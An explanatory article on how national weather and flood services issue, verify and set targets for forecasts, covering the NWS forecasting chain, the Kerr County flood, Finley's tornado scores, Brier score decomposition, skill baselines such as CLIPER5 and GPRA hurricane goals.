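# How weather and flood services verify and reward forecasters, and what AI prediction systems can learn from them

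## What do weather and flood services issue, and who answers for it?

National weather services are public agencies that observe and forecast the weather and warn people when it is dangerous. Flood services do the same for rivers, in some countries as part of the weather service and in others as a separate agency. Staff at both later compare the forecasts with observations to measure how good the forecasts were, which meteorologists call verification. The services use the results to choose computer models, to manage forecasters and to show the governments that fund them what they got for their money.

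The US National Weather Service (NWS) collects more than 6.3 billion observations a day and issues about 1.5 million forecasts and 50,000 warnings a year. It is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Its forecasts come from 122 local offices, 13 river forecast centers, and nine national centers, including the National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami. Each local office covers its own group of counties. The field offices report to six regional headquarters, which report to the head office near Washington.

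Australia's Bureau of Meteorology covers both weather and floods. In the United Kingdom, the Met Office forecasts the weather, but the Environment Agency issues the flood warnings for England. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization, runs global models and supplies the output to national services, which issue the public warnings. National services agree on how to measure the weather and share the data through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency. Its working group on verification compares a forecast to an experiment, which nobody would call complete before learning the result. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), its rulebook on checking forecasts, quotes that comparison.

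### From observations to a published forecast

*Additional Actions Needed to Improve the Agency's Reform Efforts* (2021), a report by GAO, whose auditors work for the US Congress, divides American weather forecasting into five steps, from collecting observations to advising the officials who have to act on the forecast.

Surface stations measure temperature and wind, and satellites scan the atmosphere. In 2021, the NWS was still launching weather balloons at least twice a day from 92 sites, mostly by hand. The Met Office uses 22 million satellite observations a day.

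These observations give a numerical weather model its starting point. The model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of physics to calculate, in short time steps, how temperature, wind and moisture will change in each box. Models differ in the area they cover, the size of their boxes and how far ahead they run. NOAA put a new regional model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, into operation on November 3, 2026. It produces a new forecast every hour for all of North America, in squares 3 kilometers across. The system replaced the NAM, a regional model in use since about 2005 (Wulfeck, *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model*, 2026). Because small errors in the starting point grow, services also run ensembles, which are sets of simulations that begin from slightly different conditions. The spread among them roughly indicates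 how uncertain the forecast is.

By now there are dozens of different predicted highs for the town. The National Weather Service combines them with a statistical program, the National Blend of Models, which runs every hour. The program first corrects each model's systematic errors, for example by subtracting two degrees from a model that is usually two degrees too warm in a particular valley. It then gives each model a weight and produces one blended value. The inputs listed in NOAA's *National Blend of Models* include Canadian, Australian and US Navy models and a 50-member ensemble from ECMWF, so the value American forecasters receive is based partly on foreign models. Meteorologists call this kind of model output guidance.

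The forecaster at the local office opens the guidance in a program named the Graphical Forecast Editor, which shows a map for each weather element and time. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecast Process*, forecasters usually start from the existing maps or a model they prefer, then raise or lower the values over all or part of the area. Once they have drawn the highs and lows, one tool fills in the hourly temperatures, and another makes sure the dew point never exceeds the temperature. They also look at neighboring offices' maps and settle differences by instant message, so that the forecast does not change abruptly at a county line. Software turns the finished maps into text, which the forecaster can reword. The service issues the result under its own name as the official forecast.

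NWS officials told GAO that forecasters could generally choose which models to use based on their own expertise and local knowledge, and that this led to inconsistency between offices. The agency started work on the Blend in 2013 partly to give all forecasters the same starting point. A service can tell whether forecasters' changes improve the forecast only if it keeps the unedited version.

At Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, the editor that forecasters use also generates a fully automated set of maps. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes the database that stores the automated and official forecasts alongside the observations. Comparing them showed that for years the Bureau had not defined what its wind forecast was meant to predict. The automated system aimed at the middle of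 the likely range for the sustained wind at a given moment, while the meteorologists aimed closer to the peak within the hour, because wind warnings depend on the peak. Neither was wrong, but the Bureau eventually split the forecast in two and defined each part, which made it possible to tell whether the automated system or the meteorologists had missed.

The same offices issue warnings, but in fewer steps. A watch means that conditions favor a hazard, and forecasters may issue it hours or days ahead. A warning means that the hazard is happening, imminent or very likely. Forecasters have little time to edit maps in the minutes before a tornado or flash flood, so the forecaster on shift decides whether to issue a warning based on radar, gauges and phone reports.

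### From rain to river level

River forecasting adds more steps after the weather forecast. Staff at a river forecast center combine rain gauge, radar and satellite data to estimate how much rain has already fallen. They then add the rain still to come, using forecasts from a national center and the local offices, which they may adjust. According to the National Weather Service, forecasters judge how much future rain to include, from 6 to 48 hours' worth, based on the weather and their confidence. The agency's *River Forecast Center Operations* (2021) cautions that the public may assume the river forecast already counts all the rain from an approaching storm, and tells centers to look further ahead when moderate or worse flooding is likely.

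The National Weather Service's *ABRFC Forecast Methodology* describes, step by step, how the center for the Arkansas and Red River basins makes its forecasts. The center feeds rainfall into the Sacramento model, a catchment model that treats the ground as two soil zones and tracks how wet each one is. Wet soil absorbs less, so the same storm yields more runoff after a rainy week. The model outputs a depth of runoff over the basin, such as 0.1 inches.

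That water does not reach the gauge all at once. To spread it over time, forecasters use a unit hydrograph, a table of the flow that one inch of runoff would produce at the gauge hour by hour. In the center's example, one inch gives 4,300 cubic feet per second after 18 hours and 5,700 after 24. If 0.1 inches runs off now and another 0.1 inches six hours later, the extra flow 24 hours from now is

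0.1 × 5,700 + 0.1 × 4,300 = 1,000 cubic feet per second.

The forecaster adds to this the groundwater that feeds the river between storms and the water coming from upstream, accounting for how a flood wave is delayed and flattened as it travels. A rating curve then converts the total flow into a water level. Engineers maintain the curve by measuring the river repeatedly. The forecaster examines and modifies the output and passes it to the local office, which issues any warning to the public.

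The people who forecast the river and the people who issue flood warnings belong to different offices, even where the two offices share a site. Issuing a warning is a separate decision, so NWS web pages occasionally show a river forecast above flood level with no warning in force, usually because the forecast is very uncertain.

The flood of July 4, 2025, which killed 117 people in Kerr County, Texas, shows how local offices and river centers work together during a flood. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) gives a timeline. The local office for Austin and San Antonio issued a flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on July 3, and the river center in Fort Worth, which normally works 16 hours a day, went to round-the-clock shifts that afternoon. The local office issued a flash flood warning for part of the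 county at 1:14 a.m. on July 4. The river at Hunt started its steep rise about two hours later, at roughly 3 a.m., and by 5:10 a.m. it had reached its crest of 37.52 feet.

Several things besides forecasts mattered that night. The South Fork had no river gauge upstream of Hunt, and the NWS is not responsible for installing or funding gauges. Forecasters began phoning the county's emergency coordinator and sheriff's office at about 3:38 a.m. but did not reach the sheriff until 4:32. A river flood warning for Kerrville, downstream, went out at 3:33 a.m., but river flood warnings do not trigger alerts on mobile phones. The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not trigger them either, so the local office was already giving all its flash flood warnings a higher damage label to make sure they reached phones.

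### Who answers, and to whom

Asking whether "the forecast" was good may mean asking about a model, a forecaster, an office or an agency, and each has different judges.

| Held to account | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agency's scientists and managers; forecasters who choose among models | More or less weight in the guidance, repair, retirement |
| Individual forecaster | Managers at the forecaster's own office | Awards, training, performance ratings |
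| Office | Regional headquarters; inspectors | Changes to staffing, procedures or equipment |
| Agency | Its parent department, auditors, legislators, customers, courts | New targets, laws, budgets, damages |

A model can't bear responsibility in the ordinary sense, so people hold it to account by deciding whether to keep running it and how much to rely on it. The Blend's hourly weights automatically set how much it relies on each model, while retiring the NAM is a larger decision of the same kind. When managers and meteorologists at the Bureau decide what to automate, they use dashboards that compare automated and official forecasts over several months.

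Supervisors at the NWS judge individual forecasters. Under the agency's verification rules, scores may not be used to set the criteria for rating a forecaster, and managers should keep individual results confidential. The reasoning is that no two forecasters face the same weather. At a river center, the senior forecaster answers for the timeliness and accuracy of what the shift issues, and the hydrologist in charge answers for the quality of the center's services as a whole.

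Offices report on their own performance to higher levels of the agency. Under the National Weather Service's *NWS Performance and Evaluation* (2021), each office analyzes its results, including "trends, patterns, deficiencies, and lessons learned", and regional headquarters checks that it follows the rules. Inspectors sometimes visit a single office, as when staff of the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2002) went to Chanhassen, Minnesota, in 2001 to see how effectively the office there delivered warnings and forecasts. Agency leaders can also judge an office wrongly. In 2019 the office in Birmingham, Alabama, contradicted President Trump in a tweet about Hurricane Dorian, and agency leaders publicly rebuked it for reasons that had little to do with its forecast. The inspector general later found that the rebuke was wrong and made under pressure from the White House, according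 to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details political pressure in Sharpiegate*.

The agency has the most reviewers. Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, it reports yearly numerical goals, its parent department checks the measures, and auditors compare results with goals. In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025), the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported that since fiscal 2011 the NWS had usually met its goal for limiting false tornado alarms but had consistently missed its goals for detecting tornadoes and giving advance notice. Congress also sets requirements directly, as in a 2017 law that told NOAA to improve its hurricane forecasts. The Inspector General's *NOAA Should Assess Opportunities to Improve Hurricane Forecasts and Warnings* concluded that the forecasts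 had improved but that the agency was only partly meeting the law's requirements.

In Britain the customers do much of this work. The government pays the Met Office for a public weather service under a formal agreement, and an independent customer group sets the targets, monitors the results and advises ministers. The Met Office's *Public Weather Service Customer Group* lists the members, who come from bodies that use the forecasts, such as the police, the fire service and the Environment Agency. The flood agency therefore helps judge the weather service whose rain forecasts it depends on.

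Courts play a smaller part, at least in the United States. In a suit over a forecast, the defendant is the government rather than the forecaster, and federal law shields the government from liability for many policy choices. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), an appeals court overturned an award to the families of fishermen who drowned in a storm in 1980, although the trial judge had found the government negligent over a broken weather buoy.

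Even people who know the system well confuse these levels. After the Texas flood, members of Congress asked about the agency's response and staffing, while the inspector general examined what one office had done. The review compared that office's warnings with the agency's yearly goal of 65 minutes' notice for flash floods. The NWS estimated that Hunt had 106 minutes' notice and Kerrville had 26. NOAA objected that 65 minutes is an average over all flash flood warnings, of which there are more than 4,000 a year, and does not define success in any single event. NOAA's arithmetic is right, since a service can meet an average while many individual warnings fall well short of it. But if the goal applies only to the average, it can't be used to judge the warnings that night, and the reviewers did not assess whether the notice was sufficient.

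### AI prediction systems

An AI prediction system is a machine-learned system that routinely issues predictions that people or other systems act on. "Machine-learned" means that its developers fitted it to past data instead of writing out the rules. It is operational when it is in regular service rather than on trial. Examples include a hospital program that scores patients through the day for their risk of sepsis and a bank's program for spotting fraudulent card payments.

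Weather services now run AI prediction systems themselves. NOAA has put a set of AI global models into operation, including the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System, which learned from past weather and needs a fraction of the computing power of a physics-based model. These models provide guidance at the model step of the forecasting chain. NWS spokesperson Erica Grow Cei said they supplement the physics models and are not meant to replace them, TechSpot reported. Hurricane forecasters also increasingly use AI, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Weather is a natural comparison for AI prediction in other fields because services issue forecasts every day, see the outcome soon afterwards and have decades of records.

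## How is a forecast scored, and what counts as skill?

In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting twice a day whether conditions were favorable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. More than 95% of the forecasts from the first three months were correct, according to a paper published that July. Within half a year three critics had replied with better ways to score the forecasts. Several of their formulas are still in use, mostly under other people's names, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996).

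Finley counted "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. That sorts the 2,803 forecasts into four groups:

| | Tornado reported | No tornado reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives |

Adding the two kinds of correct forecast gives (28 + 2,680) / 2,803 = 96.6%. In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could beat this score by always forecasting no tornado. That forecast would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert thought Finley's mistake was to treat both kinds of forecast as equally hard. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so nearly all of the 96.6% comes from correct forecasts of no tornado.

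### Scores for yes-or-no forecasts

The obvious repair is to leave the quiet cases out, and most of the scores now in use for warnings do so.

| Score | Formula | Finley | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | (hits + correct negatives) / all forecasts | 96.6% | Quiet cases swamp it |
| Probability of detection | hits / (hits + misses) | 28/51 = 55% | More warnings can only raise it |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | 72/100 = 72% | Takes no account of misses |
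| Critical success index | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 28/123 = 23% | Lower for rarer events |
| Peirce's score | probability of detection − share of quiet cases with a false alarm | 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52 | Barely moves with false alarms when events are rare |

Probability of detection and the false alarm ratio are informative only together. A forecaster who forecast a tornado in every district every time would detect all 51 tornadoes, but 98% of the forecasts would be false alarms.

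The critical success index combines misses and false alarms into one number, but it counts them as equally bad. Gilbert proposed it in 1884, two meteorologists reinvented it in 1949 as the "threat score", and another group gave it its present name in 1975. The National Hurricane Center now uses it to check forecasts of rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's top winds within 24 hours.

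Gilbert immediately saw that the index was flawed because guesses hit more often when an event is common. He corrected it by subtracting the hits expected from luck. Scattering 100 tornado forecasts at random over Finley's 2,803 cases would produce an expected 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits, so the corrected score is (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216. The correction hardly changes the score for tornadoes, but it does for rain. The WMO's verification group, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, gives a made-up year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms and 23 misses. The critical success index for that year is 0.57, and the correction lowers it to 0.44.

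In the journal *Science*, the philosopher Charles S. Peirce instead asked what fraction of the forecasts an infallible forecaster would have to make, with a random guesser making the rest, to reproduce Finley's results. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado and never raises a false alarm, while the guesser predicts tornadoes at the same rate whether or not one occurs. Subtracting the share of quiet cases with a false alarm from the share of tornadoes detected therefore cancels out the guesser and leaves the infallible fraction, which for Finley is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

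Peirce's score works badly for rare events. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, while his critical success index would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.14. Quiet cases are so numerous that false alarms barely affect Peirce's score, which ends up close to the probability of detection, as CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, an Australian teaching page, points out. A service that judged its tornado warnings this way could warn far too often with little drop in its score.

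The score also depends on what counts as a hit. A critic named Curtis scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 with Gilbert's uncorrected ratio and got 0.21. Merging neighboring districts, which turned some near misses into hits, raised the score to 0.40. Another critic, Hazen, weighted each tornado by its distance from the center of the district and got 49%. Curtis concluded that forecasters should not use fixed districts but should draw a movable area around the danger each day. The Weather Bureau adopted a very similar approach when it began official tornado forecasts in the early 1950s.

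By 1893 the German climatologist Wladimir Köppen had given up on finding one score for every purpose and recommended publishing the whole table of four counts. Murphy largely agreed a century later. Every score is calculated from those counts, and any single score loses some of the information in them.

### Scores for probabilities

Finley could choose between only two words. A modern forecaster can say that the chance of rain is 30%, and then no single outcome proves the forecast right or wrong. It takes a run of forecasts to judge one. The standard tool comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but their real estimate, and chose the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

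Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and N is the number of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80%, 30% and 10% chance of rain on three days, and it rains only on the first. The score is (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.047. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Brier's example used ten real forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could do no better than say 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Nobody knows beforehand that it will rain three times in ten, though, and a forecaster who relied on a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.44. All three scores are twice what today's version would give, because Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain". By the time *A new measure of forecast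 skill using the Brier score* appeared in 1988, the National Weather Service was using a slightly modified version of the score for its rain probabilities.

A Brier score mixes together things that a manager would want to separate, such as whether the forecaster's percentages can be taken at face value and whether the weather was hard to predict. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through an example with 64 forecasts, 30 of which the event followed:

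| Stated probability | Forecasts | Event happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The calibration term is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in the same row, weighted by the number of forecasts. It comes to 0.012 here, mostly because the event happened on two of the eight occasions when the forecaster had ruled it out. Resolution is the average squared gap between each row's observed frequency and the overall frequency, 30/64 or 47%. It is 0.061, and because it measures how well the forecasts sort likely cases from unlikely ones, it counts in the forecaster's favor. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus itself, 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.249. The forecaster has no influence on it at all. Then, apart from rounding:

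Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.012 − 0.061 + 0.249 = 0.199

A forecaster who gives a 47% chance every day, for an event that happens on 47% of days, has perfect calibration but no resolution. These forecasts don't help anyone decide what to do on a particular day.

Calibration is the easiest of the three parts to repair. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the calibration term equals the improvement from relabeling the forecasts, for example by changing every "0%" to "25%" and every "100%" to "88%". In Kolassa's example, relabeling would lower the score from 0.199 to 0.188. Any further improvement has to come from information that better distinguishes the cases. The gain from relabeling is somewhat overstated because the new labels come from the same outcomes used for scoring, and Siegert warns that the method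 breaks down when there are nearly as many labels as forecasts.

The score of Finley's forecasts depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to his two labels. Read as probabilities of 100% and 0%, the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034. Forecasting 1.8% every time, the overall frequency of tornadoes, would have scored 0.018, which is nearly twice as good. But a tornado followed 28% of Finley's "favorable" forecasts and 0.9% of the "unfavorable" ones. Replacing the labels with those percentages lowers the score to 0.015, which is 14% better than the constant forecast. So Finley did know something about tornadoes, but the yes-or-no format hid it. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle found the same 14% in 1885 with a different-looking but equivalent formula.

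All of these Brier scores are close to zero because tornadoes are rare, so a score means little without another forecast's score to compare it with.

### Skill and the choice of baseline

That "something else" is the baseline, a simple reference forecast that a real forecast must beat. Skill is the percentage by which the forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's. The NHC's version is in Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*:

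skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A perfect forecast has 100% skill, one that scores the same as the baseline has 0%, and one that scores worse has negative skill. Measured against the constant 47% forecast, Kolassa's forecasts have a skill of 100 × (0.249 − 0.199) / 0.249 = 20%.

A skill score depends heavily on the baseline. The traditional choice is climatology, the long-term average for the place and season. Siegert thinks it is often a poor one, because it makes the forecast look better than it is wherever there is a trend or the weather tends to persist. Siegert scored one US model's forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe for 1983 to 2009, when summers there clearly warmed, using a score that extends Brier's idea from events to quantities. The forecasts had about 36% skill measured against climatology, and about 23% against a baseline that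 started from the previous summer's temperature.

For hurricanes, the NHC combines both kinds of simple forecast. Its baseline for a storm's path is CLIPER5, named after "climatology" and "persistence", where persistence means forecasting that present conditions will continue. This statistical model projects a path from facts about the storm itself, such as its current motion, and from the behavior of past storms, which for the Atlantic are those of 1931 to 2004. It uses no information about the present state of the atmosphere, so a forecaster who can't beat it has added nothing by using that information.

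Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of a storm's center. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the NHC's 48-hour forecasts had an average track error of 53.4 nautical miles and a skill of 72%, meaning their error was 72% smaller than CLIPER5's. CLIPER5's average error was therefore about 190 nautical miles.

The baseline also measures how difficult a season was. If CLIPER5's errors are unusually small, the storms moved in ordinary ways and any forecaster's errors should be small too. In the eastern North Pacific in 2025, the NHC's track errors were 15 to 30% below their five-year averages and set accuracy records from 24 to 120 hours ahead. CLIPER5's errors were also down, by 5 to 15% at most ranges, so easy storms account for some of the record but probably not all of it. Atlantic wind speeds were harder to forecast that year. From 60 hours on, the official errors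 were 40 to 50% larger than their recent average, but the errors of the matching wind baseline were up by as much as 90%, so skill stayed near its highest level ever.

Some critics say that CLIPER5 is a bad measure of difficulty, and that forecasters should be judged against a consensus, an average of several computer models. Suppose a hurricane is about to turn sharply north because of a weather system that every model has captured. CLIPER5 predicts that the storm will keep going straight and misses by hundreds of miles. A forecaster who copies the models gets the turn right and earns a high skill score, even though the storm was not hard to forecast. From 2023 to 2025, the NHC's Atlantic track forecasts were about as good as the best consensus models, so their skill against that baseline would be near zero.

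Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished NHC study that measured how much of the year-to-year variation in the official track error from 1990 to 2009 was associated with variation in CLIPER5's error. The share was 67% for forecasts 24 hours ahead, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. For wind speed, the equivalent baseline accounted for 50 to 69% of the variation at every range. They conclude that the baselines are suitable, "if imperfect", for a season or longer.

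That defense seems fair for the short ranges. At 120 hours it is weak, because CLIPER5 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation and the whole study rests on 20 yearly averages. It also doesn't really answer the objection, which was about judging forecasters. According to the report itself, the baselines are probably less useful for small samples such as a single storm. One forecaster's shifts over a season are also a small sample.

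CLIPER5 is still a good baseline for the long record. It needs no operational products, so the NHC can run it on storms from decades ago. A consensus improves whenever the models do, so a forecaster who improved at the same pace would show no gain in skill against it. Skill against CLIPER5 measures how much satellites, models and people together add to knowledge of past storms, while skill against the consensus measures how much the forecaster adds to the models.

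CLIPER5 has substantially lower errors when it starts from the storm position and motion that analysts work out afterwards. To keep the comparison fair, the NHC scores it using the rough estimates that forecasters had at the time.

### Comparing like with like

A model that made no forecasts for the year's hardest storms could still have a good average score. The NHC therefore compares systems only on identical cases, which it calls a "homogeneous" comparison. If one system has no forecast for a given time, the NHC excludes that time for all of them. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology does the same, as Loveday and colleagues explain in a footnote.

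The rule limits the sample to, at most, the cases covered by the least available model. The NHC admits a model to the comparison only if it was available at least two thirds of the time. Even so, including one new model that arrived after the 2025 season had begun meant leaving out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

The NHC also accounts for timing when it compares forecasters with models. It releases the forecast for 1200 UTC, the standard world time, at 1500, but the main US global model, the GFS, does not finish its 1200 run until about 1600. Because the forecaster could not have used that run, the NHC compares the forecast with the 0600 run instead, after shifting that run's track to pass through the storm's observed position at 1200.

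Even when a forecast and its baseline are scored on the same cases, pooling very different cases can make the forecast look more skillful than it is. Suppose that it rains on 90% of days in one town and 10% in another, and someone forecasts exactly those percentages every day, using only each town's climate. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.09. If the baseline is the average for both towns together, 50%, its score is 0.25 and the forecasts appear to have 64% skill. Measured against each town's own average, they have no skill. The Joint Working Group warns about this kind of pooling and suggests splitting the results by season, region or intensity, as long as each group remains large enough to give reliable results.

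### Making the record of what happened

All of these scores depend on someone observing what happened. Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct only if observers reported a funnel cloud whose path lay clearly within the district. More than 800 stations sent in reports, but Finley admitted that they were too few to cover the territory. If nobody saw a tornado, a correct forecast of it was scored as a false alarm, and a failure to forecast it was scored as a correct negative.

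Hurricanes are much harder to overlook, but the NHC still has to decide where each one was. After the storm, its specialists draw a "best track" that gives the position and top winds every six hours. They use their judgment to smooth out wobbles too brief for a six-hourly record. Even if an aircraft located the eye of a strong hurricane very precisely at noon, the best track may put the storm five to ten miles from that spot, because the noon position was not typical of its path.

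As a result, even the forecast for "now" has an error. This error hardly affects a five-day forecast, for which the average Atlantic error was 162 nautical miles in 2025, but it may matter at 12 hours, when the average was only 20. The NHC also uses the best track to decide which forecasts to score, counting a position only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being forecast. When the NHC issues a special advisory because a storm has changed unexpectedly, it still scores the original forecast.

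The NHC thus writes both the forecast and the record it uses to score it. Specialists outside the agency might draw a slightly different storm track, but at longer lead times the difference would be tiny compared with the forecast errors.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology had to choose whether to score forecasts against weather station readings or a gridded analysis, a map that fills in values between the instruments. Forecasters told the developers they would trust results based on stations more. The gridded analyses had known faults, and their rainfall maps covered the 24 hours to 9 a.m. local time, while the rain forecasts ran to 12:30 a.m. in central Australia. People also use forecasts for particular places rather than averages over grid squares.

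Station observations can also be misleading. The Bureau left out stations that poorly represented their surroundings, such as one on the edge of an exposed cliff. In one check of rain probabilities, it discarded every reading of exactly 0.2 millimeters because dew can produce that reading. In southwestern Western Australia, the automated wind forecasts were too low because the Bureau had adjusted them using a map that included readings from outside operators' stations with wind gauges at nonstandard heights. Those readings distorted both the forecasts and the check on them.

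Meteorologists mostly ignore observation errors and treat the observations as true. The Joint Working Group accepts this practice when observation errors are much smaller than forecast errors. It adds that even patchy data are usually enough to tell which of two forecasts is better.

### Three ways for a forecast to be good

Murphy's *What is a good forecast* (1993) names three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations, and it is the only one of the three that the scores above measure. Value is the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions.

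Only the forecaster can directly check whether a forecast matches their own judgment. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 40% and writes "dry" has withheld their uncertainty, even if the day stays dry. Murphy, quoted by Brown in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" and thought it generally did the most damage to both the quality and the value of forecasts.

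A high-quality forecast can have little value. The Joint Working Group's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but helps no one because everyone already expects clear skies. A forecast can also be valuable despite scoring poorly. If a model predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts every one in the wrong spot, most scores would count each storm as both a miss and a false alarm, but the forecaster writing the public forecast would still find the prediction useful.

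Suppose that protecting a district costs a fixed amount and prevents the whole loss if a tornado comes. Someone who acted on Finley's tornado forecasts would pay for protection 100 times and suffer 23 losses, while someone who never protected would suffer 51. The forecasts are worth following if the 28 avoided losses exceed the cost of protecting 100 times, that is, if a loss is more than about 3.6 times the cost of protection. If it is more than about 118 times the cost, protecting every day is better. Anyone between those two ratios would gain from Finley's forecasts, even though they were right less often than a constant forecast of "no tornado". Nichols had already reasoned in 1890 that the more serious the event, the lower the probability that justifies a warning.

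A forecast with a better score is therefore not always more useful. If a farmer covers the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 20%, a forecast of 80% on a frosty night scores better than one of 60%, but the farmer covers the crop either way. Murphy noted that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value can even fall as quality rises when quality is measured by a single score.

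Services know that the public pays for value, but they mostly measure quality because that is what they can measure. The National Weather Service wrote in 2022 that it was in the early stages of seeking objective information on value. It still had to find out from its users, among other things, what makes an event high impact and which thresholds lead them to act.

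## What targets are services set, and do targets change the warnings?

Most official targets for forecast services are for the quality of forecasts rather than their value. In the United States, these targets are the yearly goals set under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA). The NWS has goals for hurricane forecasts and tornado warnings, among others.

The Department of Commerce usually bases targets on the funding requested in the president's budget, according to its fiscal 2024 performance report (Department of Commerce, 2025). NOAA and the department's other bureaus send in their results, which go into their budget submissions to Congress and onto a public website. A result above 100% of the target counts as "exceeded", one from 90 to 100% as "met", and anything lower as "not met". Under that rule, the NWS could meet its goal of detecting 72% of tornadoes by detecting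 65%. The department doesn't seem to apply the rule everywhere, because the same report marks a Patent Office result of 79% against a target of 80% as "not met". The NHC also treats any shortfall as a miss.

### Hurricane goals

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) has two goals under the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA), both for Atlantic forecasts made 48 hours ahead, which emergency managers often use to prepare. One goal is for the average track error and the other is for the average error in intensity, a storm's top wind speed. The NHC published the goals and results up to 2011 in one table, and Cangialosi and colleagues give those for 2025.

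| Year | Track goal (nautical miles) | Track result | Wind goal (knots) | Wind result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 130 | 107.4 | none | none |
| 2008 | 109 | 87.5 | 14 | 13.6 |
| 2009 | 108 | 70.1 | 13 | 17.5 |
| 2010 | 90 | 89.1 | 13 | 15.5 |
| 2011 | 87 | 70.8 | 13 | 14.4 |
| 2025 | 52 | 53.4 | 10 | 13.7 |

The track goal was easy at first. Forecasters met it every year from 2003 to 2011, and in six of those nine years they beat it by more than 20 miles. In most years the goal tightened by only a mile, but in 2010 it dropped by 18 miles. The NHC also began that year to count tropical depressions, the weakest storms, whose tracks are harder to forecast. Forecasters beat the 2010 goal by less than a mile.

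The National Hurricane Center prefers to base its goals on the long-term trend in forecast error rather than on the latest result, because in some of the past 20 years the average error was as much as 50 miles, or nearly 50%, away from that trend. The average error rose from 70.1 miles in 2009 to 89.1 miles in 2010, so basing a goal on the 2009 result would have been a mistake. However, forecasters who improve exactly on schedule will still miss a goal on the trend line in about half of all years.

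In 2025 the NHC narrowly missed its track goal and missed its wind goal by a wide margin. The baselines from the previous section show that these two results are misleading.

| Atlantic forecasts, 48 hours ahead | Track (nautical miles) | Wind (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for 2025 | 52 | 10 |
| Official error, 2025 | 53.4 | 13.7 |
| Official error, 2020–24 | 58.7 | 10.0 |
| Baseline error, 2025 | 190.6 | 23.1 |
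| Baseline error, 2020–24 | 203.1 | 16.5 |
| Skill, 2025 | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| Skill, 2020–24 | 71.1% | 39.4% |

At this range the wind baseline's error was 40% larger than usual. If forecasters had shown the same 40.7% skill in a year of ordinary difficulty, their wind error would have been 16.5 × (1 − 0.407) = 9.8 knots, and they would have met the goal. The same calculation for track gives an error of 203.1 × (1 − 0.72) = 56.9 miles, which misses the goal by more than the actual error did, because the 2025 storms' tracks were slightly easier to forecast than usual. The adjustment is rough, since the baselines explain only part of the year-to-year variation in forecast errors, but it reverses the impression that the track forecasts nearly met their goal and the wind forecasts missed theirs badly.

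Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the missed wind goal mainly to rapid intensification. The 23 episodes in 2025 made up about 10% of all forecasts, an unusually high share. No computer model would have met the goal either. At 48 hours, the best model in that year's comparison had an average error of 12.3 knots, compared with 13.1 knots for the official forecasts of the same cases.

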